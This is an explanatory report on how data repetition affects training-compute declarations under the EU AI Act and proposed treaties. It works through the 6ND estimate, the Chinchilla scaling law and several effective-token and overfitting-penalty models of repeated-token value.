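# Unique and repeated training tokens in declarations of training compute

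## What does a training compute figure leave out when data is repeated?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. Governments use the total as an early, rough sign of what a model will be able to do. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and lists four that would prohibit training above a fixed amount of compute, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

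A compute declaration is a developer's report of its training compute to a regulator, a treaty body or a rival, with any supporting figures. Existing rules rely on the developer's own number, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no independent technical mechanism for checking it in any of the three jurisdictions it covers. Even an accurate number measures only how much work the hardware did, and two runs with the same total can differ tenfold in how much unique text they used.

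### Parameters, tokens and the factor of six

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Chinchilla, the DeepMind model that gave its name to the scaling law explained below, used a list of 32,000 tokens (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*). During training, the model predicts each token from the tokens before it. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (N), the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more probable.

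The cost of this is easy to estimate. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, break it down per token. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes about 2N operations, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or 4N. That makes 6N per token, and for a run that processes D tokens:

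C ≈ 6ND

The 6ND approximation is close to more detailed counts. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations layer by layer for models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. For Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues put the simple estimate at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the detailed one at 4.06 × 10²⁵. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them N is the number of active parameters.

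D is the number of tokens processed, including every repeat. The hardware performs the same multiplications on a sentence whether the run is processing it for the first time or the tenth, so a correct count of operations has to include all ten passes. The other common way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the hours they ran, and the share of peak speed they actually achieved. This calculation doesn't use the amount of data.

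### Ten trillion tokens once, or one trillion tokens ten times

Tokens processed (D) is the total just described. Unique tokens (U) is the number of tokens in the training set, counted once each. Epochs (R) is the number of passes over the same data, so D = R × U when the developer repeats the whole set.

Suppose two developers each train a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The first has 10 trillion tokens of text and goes through them once, while the second has 1 trillion and goes through them ten times.

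| | Single-pass model | Ten-pass model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 500 billion | 500 billion |
| Unique tokens (U) | 10 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Epochs (R) | 1 | 10 |
| Tokens processed (D) | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Processed tokens per parameter | 20 | 20 |
| Unique tokens per parameter | 20 | 2 |
| Training compute (C) | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Both developers would truthfully declare 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but their models would very probably not be equally good. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) made this kind of comparison at smaller scale in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, reducing the amount of unique text while holding model size and FLOP fixed. The models trained on less unique text were consistently worse, though only slightly when the text was repeated for just a few epochs.

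### Held-out loss and the Chinchilla law

"Worse" here means a higher held-out loss, which is the model's average prediction error on text that the developer kept out of training. The error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 1.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15 percent for the correct token.

In single-pass training, the training loss is a fair estimate of the held-out loss because each new batch is text the model has never processed. Hoffmann and colleagues used it that way. By the tenth pass over repeated data, a model can have memorised part of the text, and its training loss is then lower than its loss on new text. Muennighoff and colleagues measured loss on a separate test set for this reason. A training loss quoted beside a compute figure would make a model trained for ten passes look better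 at predicting new text than it is.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The standard one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even a perfect predictor would have, because language is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the additional error of the best possible model with N parameters, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the further error of a model trained on D tokens, compared with the best model of that size. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

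The original constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and repeated the fit. The first optimiser had stopped too early, and its constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had 20. The new fit implies about 20 and reads:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

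For the single-pass model, with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the second term is 0.041 and the third is 0.037, giving a predicted loss of 1.895. The law cannot be applied directly to the ten-pass model, because it does not specify how to count repeated tokens in D. If a repeated token lowered the loss as much as a fresh one, D would be 10 trillion and the predicted loss would again be 1.895. If the nine extra passes added nothing, D would be 1 trillion, the third term would rise to 0.085, and the predicted loss would be 1.943. The two totals are close because most of each is the floor E, but the part above the floor is about 60 percent higher in the second case.

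These figures are extrapolations, so their decimals are not very reliable. The fitting runs stopped at 500 billion tokens, a twentieth of the number in the example. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it and found that its predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew. The difference between the two cases is somewhat more reliable because it does not depend on E, N or A, but it does depend on B and β. With the original constants, it would be 0.075 instead of 0.048.

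The law assumes fresh data. Hoffmann and colleagues defined its third term for a model that makes a single pass over its data, report that all their fitting runs used less than one epoch, and left repeated data to future work. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, point out that actual training runs often violate this assumption because good text is scarce. Chinchilla's training run also violated it, going through Wikipedia 3.4 times and a large collection of web pages 1.24 times, while covering only part of its books, news and code. Based on the published proportions, roughly 130 billion of its 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 9 percent, were repeats. A run can therefore average well below one epoch and still repeat some data.

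### From declared compute to predicted capability

A verifier, such as a treaty partner, may receive a rival's compute declaration but be unable to test the model. The verifier can then use scaling laws to estimate the model's capability from that one number.

The verifier first has to split C into N and D, and would naturally guess that the rival used its compute efficiently, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Then D = 20N, so C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², and N is the square root of C/120. The ratio of 20 need not change much with scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio varies with C raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β). This exponent is close to zero because α and β are nearly equal. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the ratio falls by about 6 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. For a declared 3 × 10²⁵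 FLOP, the verifier gets 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, and uses the scaling law to predict a loss of 1.895. Finally, the verifier estimates benchmark scores from the loss. Erben and colleagues report that this works tolerably for averages over many tasks and poorly for any single task.

Every step has known weaknesses unrelated to repetition. Developers often depart from 20 tokens per parameter on purpose. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), many now train small models on far more text than that, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards, whereas GPT-3 and Gopher, two large models from before Chinchilla, had only one or two tokens per parameter. The split between parameters and tokens matters a good deal. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and scored 60.0 percent on MMLU, an exam-style test across 57 subjects. Chinchilla,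 with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, scored 67.6 percent for about the same compute. The Chinchilla law also covers only pre-training, the long first phase on general text, and Erben and colleagues warn that later training phases and computation at the time of use have weakened the link between pre-training compute and capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) still defends compute thresholds, but only as a pre-screen for models that deserve a closer look.

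A verifier can fix the first of these weaknesses by asking for N and D. Erben and colleagues recommend something similar, that developers report compute using both the hardware-based method and the 6ND method. These figures would still not reveal repetition, because the two models in the table have the same N, D and hardware hours. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a summary of the European Commission's guidance on general-purpose AI, treats compute as a combined measure of model size and training dataset size. That is correct only if "dataset size" means tokens processed. A reader who takes it to mean the amount of text the developer had will be wrong by a factor of ten about the ten-pass model.

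A verifier who treats repeated tokens as fresh ones will overestimate the model's capability. In the extreme case where the extra passes add nothing, the ten-pass model is no better than a model of the same size trained for one pass over 1 trillion tokens, which would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU's threshold. Very heavy repetition can even make a model worse, so the overestimate can be larger than this. For a regulator, an overestimate mostly means reviewing a model that did not need it. Between rivals, it could do more harm if one side speeds up to match a capability that the other does not have.

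Repetition also makes it harder to detect undeclared compute from a model's performance. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could infer compute from benchmark results and investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. This check catches hidden compute only to the extent that the compute improved the model, and repeated data improves a model less than new data does. If a developer spent 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on ten passes over its data but declared much less, the model's scores would look less suspicious than if all the data had been unique.

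A compute declaration could also list unique tokens, epochs and the deduplication level, meaning how similar two texts must be before the developer removes one. The number of unique tokens, U, depends on that level, since a news story that a hundred websites reprinted with small changes can count as one text or as a hundred. Whether to require these extra figures depends first on how much a repeated token improves the model compared with a fresh one. If it helps nearly as much, the ten-pass model is close to what the verifier expects and the omission does little harm. Erben and colleagues compared the hardware-based and 6ND compute estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so an error from repetition has to exceed that before it changes anyone's conclusion. A figure that nobody can check may also be of little use in a declaration to a rival, even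 if it would be informative if believed.

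## How much is a repeated token worth?

The standard estimate comes from Muennighoff and colleagues, who published their study in 2023 and a journal version in 2025. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 epochs. Developers of most earlier large language models had trained on their data only once. Galactica, a 2022 model for scientific text, was an exception at 4.25 epochs, but its developers trained no comparison model on unique data, so nobody could tell how much less the repeated tokens had helped than new ones would have.

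The text came from C4, a filtered collection of English web pages. Every run repeated its whole dataset and reshuffled it after each epoch. The smaller datasets were subsets of the larger ones, which minimized differences in the choice of text. The researchers let each run continue to its planned end, even if the held-out loss had started to rise, to see how bad the overfitting would get. They measured every run's final loss on the same 210 million held-out tokens.

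### Same compute, less unique text

One set of experiments reduced the amount of unique text while holding compute fixed at each of three budgets. At the largest budget, 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the model had 8.7 billion parameters and was trained on 178 billion tokens. In one run, all 178 billion tokens were unique. The other runs used from 88 billion down to 4 billion unique tokens, repeated for 2 to 44 epochs to reach the same total.

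The model that went through 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than the single-epoch model. That sounds negligible, but most of the loss is the floor E. For C4, Muennighoff and colleagues use this version of the Chinchilla law, which they fitted to 54 of the original data points:

L = 1.87 + 521/N^0.353 + 1488/D^0.353

It predicts a loss of about 2.19 for the single-epoch model, so a 0.5 percent difference is about 0.011. If a shortage of fresh text caused the whole difference, the four-epoch model, with only a quarter of the fresh text, still did as well as one trained on roughly 150 billion fresh tokens.

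The researchers also tested the models on 19 language tasks and rescaled the scores so that random guessing gives zero. For the two smaller budgets, they trained five models per setting with different random seeds. The 2.8-billion-parameter models averaged 20.9 after one epoch, 20.6 after four, 19.2 after 14 and 14.1 after 44. The 8.7-billion-parameter models scored 26.2 after one epoch, 24.3 after three and 26.8 after four. Repetition can't explain the dip at three epochs, so these averages are too noisy to show a small loss in ability. They do support the claim that ability drops substantially after 44 epochs but not after four. The trend was similar on OSCAR, a noisier web collection.

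### Same text, more compute

The other experiments fixed the amount of unique text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied both model size and epochs. Repetition looks much better when compared with stopping after one pass. With 1.5 billion unique tokens, the compute-optimal model for a single epoch had a loss of 4.36. The best model trained on the same text, which was larger and trained for many epochs, reached 2.86. With 100 million tokens, the loss fell from 8.10 to 3.72.

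A developer who has run out of new text should usually keep training on the text it already has, even though new text would be better. A verifier who ignored the extra passes would therefore underestimate the model.

### From a geometric series to effective tokens

Effective tokens (D′) are the number of fresh tokens that would have given the same loss as the repeated data. Muennighoff and colleagues derive a formula for them from one assumption, that each pass over a text is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before. If that fraction is δ, the first pass is worth U, the second (1 − δ)U, the third (1 − δ)²U, and so on. Over R epochs this adds up to:

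D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^(R−1)U

Everything after the first term is a geometric series, which has a known sum:

D′ = U + U · ((1 − δ)/δ) · (1 − (1 − δ)^(R−1))

As R grows, the last bracket approaches 1, and the repeats together approach (1 − δ)/δ times U. The researchers name this limit R_D*. When δ is small, (1 − δ)^(R−1) is close to e^(−(R−1)/R_D*), and the formula becomes:

D′ = U + U · R_D* · (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R_D*))

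The exponential approximation is good enough for this purpose. In the study's example, the model trains for five epochs and each pass is worth 75 percent of the one before. The exact sum is 1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42 + 0.32, or 3.05 times U. The approximation, with R_D* = 0.75/0.25 = 3, gives 3.21 times U.

To find R_D*, the researchers put D′ in place of D in the Chinchilla law and fitted the result to 182 of their runs. They got 15.4, which means that each pass is worth about 6 percent less than the one before. With R_D* rounded to 15, the formula gives these values:

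| Epochs (R) | Effective tokens, as a multiple of U | Effective share of tokens processed (D′/D) | Value of the last pass, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 98% | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% | 85% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 82% | 65% |
| 10 | 7.8 | 78% | 57% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 66% | 38% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 37% | 8% |
| 100 | 16.0 | 16% | 0.1% |

Effective tokens can't exceed U + 15U, or 16 times the unique text, however long training continues. A developer with 1 trillion unique tokens could repeat them any number of times and, for a model of a given size, would never do better than with a single pass over 16 trillion fresh tokens. For the ten-pass model, the formula gives 7.8 trillion effective tokens instead of 10 trillion.

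### The discount on excess parameters

The table leaves out the half of the formula that concerns models too large for their text. A model with 1 billion parameters is already more than large enough to learn everything in a single token, so growing it further can't help when that is all the text there is. But under the Chinchilla law, growing it to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the training text is a single token or a billion tokens.

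Muennighoff and colleagues therefore discount parameters in the same way as data. They start from U_N, the best model size for a single pass over the unique text, which in their fit is 0.051 × U, or about one parameter for every 20 unique tokens. If a model is larger than that, R_N is its excess, N/U_N − 1, and the effective number of parameters is:

N′ = U_N + U_N · R_N* · (1 − e^(−R_N/R_N*))

The fit gives R_N* = 5.3, so excess parameters lose value about three times as fast as repeated tokens. Effective parameters can't exceed 6.3 times U_N.

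This second discount matters more than the first in the four-epoch run. The best single-pass model for 44 billion unique tokens would have 2.2 billion parameters. The 8.7-billion-parameter model was about four times too large, so the formula reduces its parameter count to 7.2 billion. With only the discount on repeated tokens, the formula predicts a 0.2 percent rise in loss. Including the discount on parameters raises the prediction to 0.7 percent. The measured rise was 0.5 percent.

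The same happens with the ten-pass model. Its 1 trillion unique tokens suit a model with 51 billion parameters, so its 500 billion parameters count as only 270 billion. Together, the two discounts raise its predicted loss by 0.013 over the single-pass model. If the nine extra passes were worth nothing, the increase under the ordinary Chinchilla law would be 0.048. The parameter discount accounts for nearly three quarters of the 0.013, so putting only the study's D′ into the ordinary Chinchilla law misses most of the predicted increase in loss from repetition.

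The researchers tested the parameter discount by training two models, each with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The ordinary Chinchilla law gives 8.7 billion parameters and 7.1 epochs for that budget, while the new formula gives 6.3 billion parameters and 9.7 epochs. The smaller model had a lower loss (2.359 against 2.376) and a higher average score on the 19 tasks (25.9 against 23.5). Galactica's largest version had 106 billion unique tokens and 120 billion parameters, equivalent to about 34 billion parameters under the formula. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that training a 40-billion-parameter model for 12.75 epochs would have been a better use of the same compute, though they caution that they fitted the formula to web pages, not scientific text.

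The increase in loss from repeating tokens is hard to separate from the increase due to excess parameters. With N and D fixed, halving the unique text doubles both the number of epochs and the ratio of the model's size to the best size for its text. Only the experiments that vary model size and epochs separately can distinguish the two effects. The study's comparison of alternative fits to the same 182 runs shows how uncertain the split is. R² is the share of the variation in loss that a fit explains.

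| What the fit discounts | R_D* | D′/D at 10 epochs | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 100% | 0.14 |
| Parameters only | none | 100% | 0.17 |
| Data only | 2.9 | 38% | 0.74 |
| Both, with the exponential formula | 15.4 | 78% | 0.78 |
| Both, with the exact geometric series | about 95 | 95% | 0.81 |

The exact series fits slightly better than the exponential version, but the researchers kept the exponential version because it has fewer terms and is easier to interpret. In the exact series, a repeated token loses only about 1 percent of its value per pass, and the discount on excess parameters is much steeper to compensate. The 182 runs are strong evidence that repeated tokens lose value, because fits that discount nothing or only parameters do badly. The evidence that they lose 6 percent per pass is much weaker. A verifier who wants to discount only the data should use 2.9 for R_D*,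 because 15 applies only when excess parameters are discounted too.

### Where 4, 16 and 40 epochs come from

People often quote three numbers from this study as if they were the same kind of limit.

The four-epoch figure comes from experiments. In the largest one, the loss after four epochs was within 0.5 percent of the single-epoch run, and the researchers found no significant difference on the language tasks. They describe this much repetition as "almost as good as new data", which is consistent with the formula's 93 percent. Four epochs is still slightly worse than new data, and a fifth widens the gap only a little.

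Sixteen epochs is the first pass plus 15 repeats, where 15 is the fitted constant R_D*. The value of a further pass does not change abruptly there. By the formula, it is half that of fresh text after about 10 repeats and 37 percent after 15, so Muennighoff and colleagues are using the term loosely when they call R_D* roughly the "half-life" of repeated data. They describe 16 epochs as the point up to which repetition brings meaningful gains. This marker is the least certain of the three because the constant varies from 3 to 95 depending on the form of the fit.

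The figure of 40 epochs comes from the study's opening chart, which follows a 4.2-billion-parameter model as it repeats 12 billion unique tokens. The chart labels the point at 480 billion tokens processed "At 40 epochs, repeating is worthless", which refers to further passes. By then the model has gained 14.9U of the 16U that the formula allows, so the earlier repeats were worth a great deal. Forty epochs is not a limit for every model. With 100 million unique tokens and 146 million parameters, the best result came at 59 epochs, and removing near-duplicates from the text beforehand didn't change that.

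### When more epochs raise the loss

In the formula, D′ never falls as the number of epochs grows, so the predicted loss can level off but never rise. In the 44-epoch runs, however, the held-out loss began to rise midway through training, and Muennighoff and colleagues note that their formula significantly underestimates the final loss of such runs. In the experiments with fixed text, adding parameters and epochs also lowered the loss up to a point and then raised it. For some small models, the loss went up at around 200 epochs and later came down again, a pattern called double descent.

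The researchers left most of these runs out of the fit because a formula whose output can only fall or level off cannot match them. When they later tried a formula that allows excess epochs and parameters to do harm, they restored the runs, for a total of 296. The main fit had therefore omitted 114 runs, more than a third. The value of 15 describes repetition that goes reasonably well, not an average over all the runs they trained.

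They had two reasons for this choice. First, they believe that the rise in loss is a sign of poorly chosen training settings, and that regularization would prevent it. Regularization covers methods that discourage a model from memorising its training text, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training. They argue that with the right amount of regularization, extra epochs and parameters would at worst have no effect. Second, a developer who sees the held-out loss rising can stop training or use a smaller model, so it isn't very useful to know how high the loss would otherwise go.

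The study offers little evidence for the first reason. The loss rose even though all the runs used common values for dropout and weight decay (0.1 for each). The researchers also tested µP, a method for choosing learning rates and similar settings for large models. It raised the loss, and models with more than 2 billion parameters still did worse on 100 million tokens than models with 200 million to 1 billion. They point out that µP doesn't set the dropout rate, so stronger regularization might still have worked. The alternative formula lets loss rise by weakening the exponents of the Chinchilla law. It predicted that the returns to repetition would diminish much more slowly than they do, and the researchers dropped it.

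The practical reason is sound for a developer but less so for a verifier. A declaration reports all the compute the developer spent, including any spent after the model had stopped improving. If the developer kept the final model from a run that had gone on too long, the formula would overestimate the model's performance, and the verifier would have no held-out loss to check the estimate against.

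Later studies suggest that the problem extends beyond a few extreme runs. When Lovelace and colleagues applied the formula to the original data, including all runs of up to 64 epochs, it fitted much worse than a law with an added penalty for overfitting. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) ran smaller experiments, in which some repeated runs could be compared with a single-pass run on the same amount of text. About a quarter of those repeated runs ended with a higher loss than the single pass, which the formula rules out.

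The constant also depends on the type of model and how it is trained. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, 2025) fitted the same formula to diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one, and got an R_D* of about 500. Muennighoff and colleagues expect that a higher learning rate would make returns diminish sooner, but they kept most training settings fixed and didn't test this. They also always repeated the whole dataset, so their formula doesn't cover runs that repeat only part of it. The estimate of 7.8 trillion effective tokens assumes that R_D* stays the same from their largest fixed-compute experiment up to the ten-pass model, which used about 3,000 times as much compute.

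## Why do studies disagree about how many epochs are safe?

The effective-token formula has one constant for repeated tokens, so a repeated token counts the same in a model with 10 million parameters as in one with 500 billion. Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) reported in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* that repetition harms larger models more. They trained three sizes of T5, an older design with separate parts for reading and producing text. Every run processed about 34 billion tokens of C4. Some runs used only unique text, while others made 64 passes through 537 million tokens or 256 passes through 134 million. The largest model trained on 134 million unique tokens did worse than the second largest trained on 537 million, although it used more compute.

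A larger model has more parameters and uses more compute per token, so Xue and colleagues varied the two separately. A mixture-of-experts version with twice the parameters and about the same compute overfitted more than the ordinary model. A version that used each layer's parameters twice, and so had half as many for the same compute, overfitted less. When they kept the number of parameters fixed and raised the compute per token up to fourfold, overfitting didn't clearly increase. A mixture-of-experts model followed almost the same overfitting curve as an ordinary model with a similar total number of parameters, while using about a third of the compute.

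This matters for compute declarations because the N in 6ND includes only active parameters. If the result holds for current models, a verifier of a mixture-of-experts model needs the number of active parameters to check the compute and the total number of parameters to judge the effect of repetition.

### A penalty that grows with model size

Lovelace and colleagues put model size into the law directly. In their version a repeated token counts fully towards D, but every extra epoch also adds a penalty for overfitting. The simplest form is:

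L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P·(R − 1)·N/U

P is a fitted constant. With one epoch, the penalty is zero and the formula is the ordinary Chinchilla law. With more epochs, the third term shrinks and the penalty grows, so the loss can fall at first and then rise, which is impossible under the effective-token formula.

Lovelace and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of FineWeb, a filtered web collection, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the Chinchilla constants to only the single-epoch runs, then held them fixed while fitting the penalty. On the 81 repeated runs, the one-constant penalty explained 95 percent of the variation in loss, compared with 58 percent for the effective-token formula. A four-constant version of the penalty explained 99 percent. In that version, the penalty grows with the number of extra epochs to the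 power 1.7, so each further pass does more harm than the one before.

On 158 configurations from the 2023 study, which Lovelace and colleagues had not used to develop the penalty, the one-constant version explained 94 percent of the variation among repeated runs, compared with 87 percent for the formula that discounts both data and parameters. The form of the law carried over to these runs, but its constant, P, was about eight times larger on FineWeb (0.023) than on the 2023 runs (0.0029).

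For the ten-pass model, with 500 billion parameters and 1 trillion unique tokens, (R − 1)·N/U is 4.5. The penalty is 0.013 with the smaller constant and 0.10 with the larger. Training on 9 trillion more fresh tokens would lower the loss by about 0.048 from its value after one pass. The nine repeats are therefore well worth having if the smaller constant is right. With the larger one, the second pass still lowers the loss a little, but each later pass raises it, and after ten passes the model is worse than after one. The four-constant version fitted to FineWeb gives a penalty of 3.9, about twice the model's entire loss. This absurd result shows that a fit to models of up to 1 billion parameters is a poor guide to one with 500 billion.

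Lovelace and colleagues also tested each law by training the model that makes the best use of a fixed budget according to that law. These are the results for 500 million unique tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Law used to choose the model | With 10¹⁹ FLOP | With 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh | 390 million parameters, 8 epochs: 18.95 | 700 million parameters, 10 epochs: 20.44 |
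| Effective tokens and parameters | 550 million parameters, 6 epochs: 18.65 | 950 million parameters, 7 epochs: 19.34 |
| Overfitting penalty, four constants | 700 million parameters, 5 epochs: 18.48 | 2.2 billion parameters, 3 epochs: 17.73 |

At the larger budget, the model with 2.2 billion parameters had a loss 0.087 lower than the one with 950 million. In the other two rows, the developer would have doubled the compute and ended up with a worse model, which is just as interesting for a verifier.

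The winning model, however, processed only 1.5 billion tokens in total, or 0.7 per parameter, far fewer than the usual 20. A verifier who assumed the usual ratio would infer from 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP that the model had about 400 million parameters, less than a fifth of the true number.

### Why the 2023 advice was the opposite

Muennighoff and colleagues advised developers with little data to train smaller models for more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the base scaling law in that 2023 study, which took its constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. The Muennighoff and Hoffmann groups both used C4, but they prepared the text differently and used different training code. The borrowed constants explained only 71 percent of the variation among the 2023 study's own single-epoch runs, which repeated no data, while constants fitted to those runs explained 99 percent.

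With the better base law, R_N* rose from 5.3 to about 3,300. R_N* sets how fast excess parameters lose value, and at 3,300 the formula barely discounts them. The discount had mostly been compensating for errors in the earlier base law. Removing it shifts the formula's optimum toward larger models and fewer epochs, as the penalty also does.

One result from 2023 seems to contradict this, but it can be explained without the parameter discount. The discount correctly predicted that a model with 6.3 billion parameters would beat one with 8.7 billion. But the ordinary Chinchilla law, with the constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the C4 runs, also predicts a loss about 0.005 lower for the smaller model, even when every repeated token is counted as new, because the larger model was too large for its compute.

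The correction also changes the constant for the version that discounts only the data. It was 2.9 with the borrowed base law and is 23.8 with the refitted one, on a slightly different selection of runs. Neither value means much without its base law.

### One run, two baselines

Chai and Xiong first measured the effects of repetition, then fitted them. Their main grid has 175 runs on web text from Common Crawl, with 23 million to 361 million parameters, 5 to 300 processed tokens per parameter, and 1 to 16 epochs. They compare each repeated run with two others of the same model size. One makes a single pass over the same unique text, which shows how much the repeats helped. The other uses the same compute as the repeated run but makes a single pass over fresh tokens, which shows how much worse the result is when tokens are repeated.

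For the first comparison they define the value of a repeated token, η, as:

η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

U_eq is the run's number of effective tokens. If η is 1, the repeated tokens were as useful as fresh ones, and if it is 0, they added nothing. In one run, Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model for two epochs on 25 billion unique tokens. Its loss was 1.0308 bits per byte, a unit that doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. According to a curve through four single-epoch runs, 46.2 billion fresh tokens would have given the same loss, so η = (46.2 − 25)/(50 − 25) = 0.85.

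That number is much less certain than it looks. The loss curve is so flat at this point that a change in loss of 0.002 bits per byte, the smallest difference the study treats as real, can shift η to anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12.

At every budget in the grid, a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as the same amount of fresh text. After eight epochs, the repeated tokens were worth on average 0.65 times as much as fresh ones at 300 tokens per parameter, but at 5 tokens per parameter they either didn't help or did harm.

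For the comparison at equal compute, Chai and Xiong found that one quantity accounts for nearly all the excess loss ΔL, measured in bits per byte:

ΔL = 0.0203 · z^1.07, where z = (R − 1)·N/U

z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. Lovelace and colleagues use the same ratio in their simplest penalty. The parameter count, N, includes the embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers the model can process. The formula explains 96 percent of the variation among the 113 runs that repeated data and had an excess loss large enough to measure. Four epochs at 20 processed tokens per parameter means 5 unique tokens per parameter, so z is 3/5 and the excess loss is about 0.012 bits per byte. That agrees with the 2023 finding that four epochs are almost as good as new data.

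The same run can look safe against one baseline and unsafe against the other. In another experiment, Chai and Xiong gave each model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. The models trained on web text still did better after 12 epochs than after one, by 0.014 to 0.043 bits per byte. But z is at least 4.4 for these runs, so by the formula they were roughly 0.1 bits per byte worse than models trained with the same compute on only fresh text. A developer with no more text would call 12 epochs safe, while a verifier who judged the model by its declared compute alone would have overestimated it.

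Chai and Xiong also give a half-value point, R_c, the number of epochs at which η has fallen to one half:

R_c ≈ 2.7 · (D/N)^0.24

The measured values of R_c were about 4 to 5 epochs at up to 20 processed tokens per parameter and 10 to 12 at 300. R_c rises because the harm from repeating text falls almost in proportion as unique tokens per parameter increase, while the benefit of using fresh text instead shrinks much more slowly. By the same definition, the effective-token formula with a constant of 15 reaches half value at about 25 epochs for every model, though it also attributes part of the harm to excess parameters.

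### What happens when the model grows

In Chai and Xiong's formula, the effect of model size depends entirely on how the amount of unique text changes with it. They checked this with three more sets of runs.

In the first, eight models had the same 1 billion unique tokens. Since U was fixed, z grew with the model, and the larger models reached their lowest loss sooner:

| Parameters | Epochs at the lowest loss |
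|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 |
| 252 million | 7.9 |
| 511 million | 5.8 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 |

The three models below 127 million parameters were still not clearly getting worse after 64 epochs.

The trend almost disappeared when the number of unique tokens (U) grew in proportion to the number of parameters (N). At 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

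When the researchers fixed D/N, the trend reversed slightly. They trained five models on 20 processed tokens per parameter, with half of the tokens coming from a subset repeated eight times. On web text, the excess loss fell from 0.032 bits per byte at 45 million parameters to 0.022 at 1.2 billion. For a given pattern of repetition, fixing D/N also fixes U/N, so z would stay constant if embeddings didn't count. But embeddings make up a much smaller share of large models than of small ones, so z falls as the model grows. Among much larger models, that share hardly changes, so the reversal should fade.

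The difference in z explains most of the apparent contradiction between the two 2023 studies. Xue and colleagues gave larger models the same small amount of text and repeated it up to 256 times, so z became very large. In the other study's best-known comparison, z was about 0.6. A developer who finds that four epochs work well can expect the same of a model ten times larger only if the amount of unique text also grows tenfold. If the developer has already used all the good text available, fewer epochs will be safe for the larger model.

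With its FineWeb constants, Lovelace and colleagues' more detailed penalty instead grows roughly with the square root of model size, even when U/N stays the same. This growth disappears with stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, so it may depend on the training settings. Both studies tested too few model sizes to show how the growth continues at larger scale.

### The conflict over tokens per parameter

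Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, kept the idea of effective tokens but let the constant vary. In the notation used here, their formula for the average value of a repeated token is:

η = (R*/(R − 1)) · (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R*)), where R* = K · (U/N)^−0.42 · N^−0.41

K is about 56,000. As before, R* is the most that any number of repeats can be worth, as a multiple of the unique text. It now falls when the model grows at a fixed ratio of unique tokens to parameters, and also when that ratio rises. Chai and Xiong found that raising the ratio had the opposite effect. For a given number of epochs, repeats kept more of their value when there were more tokens per parameter.

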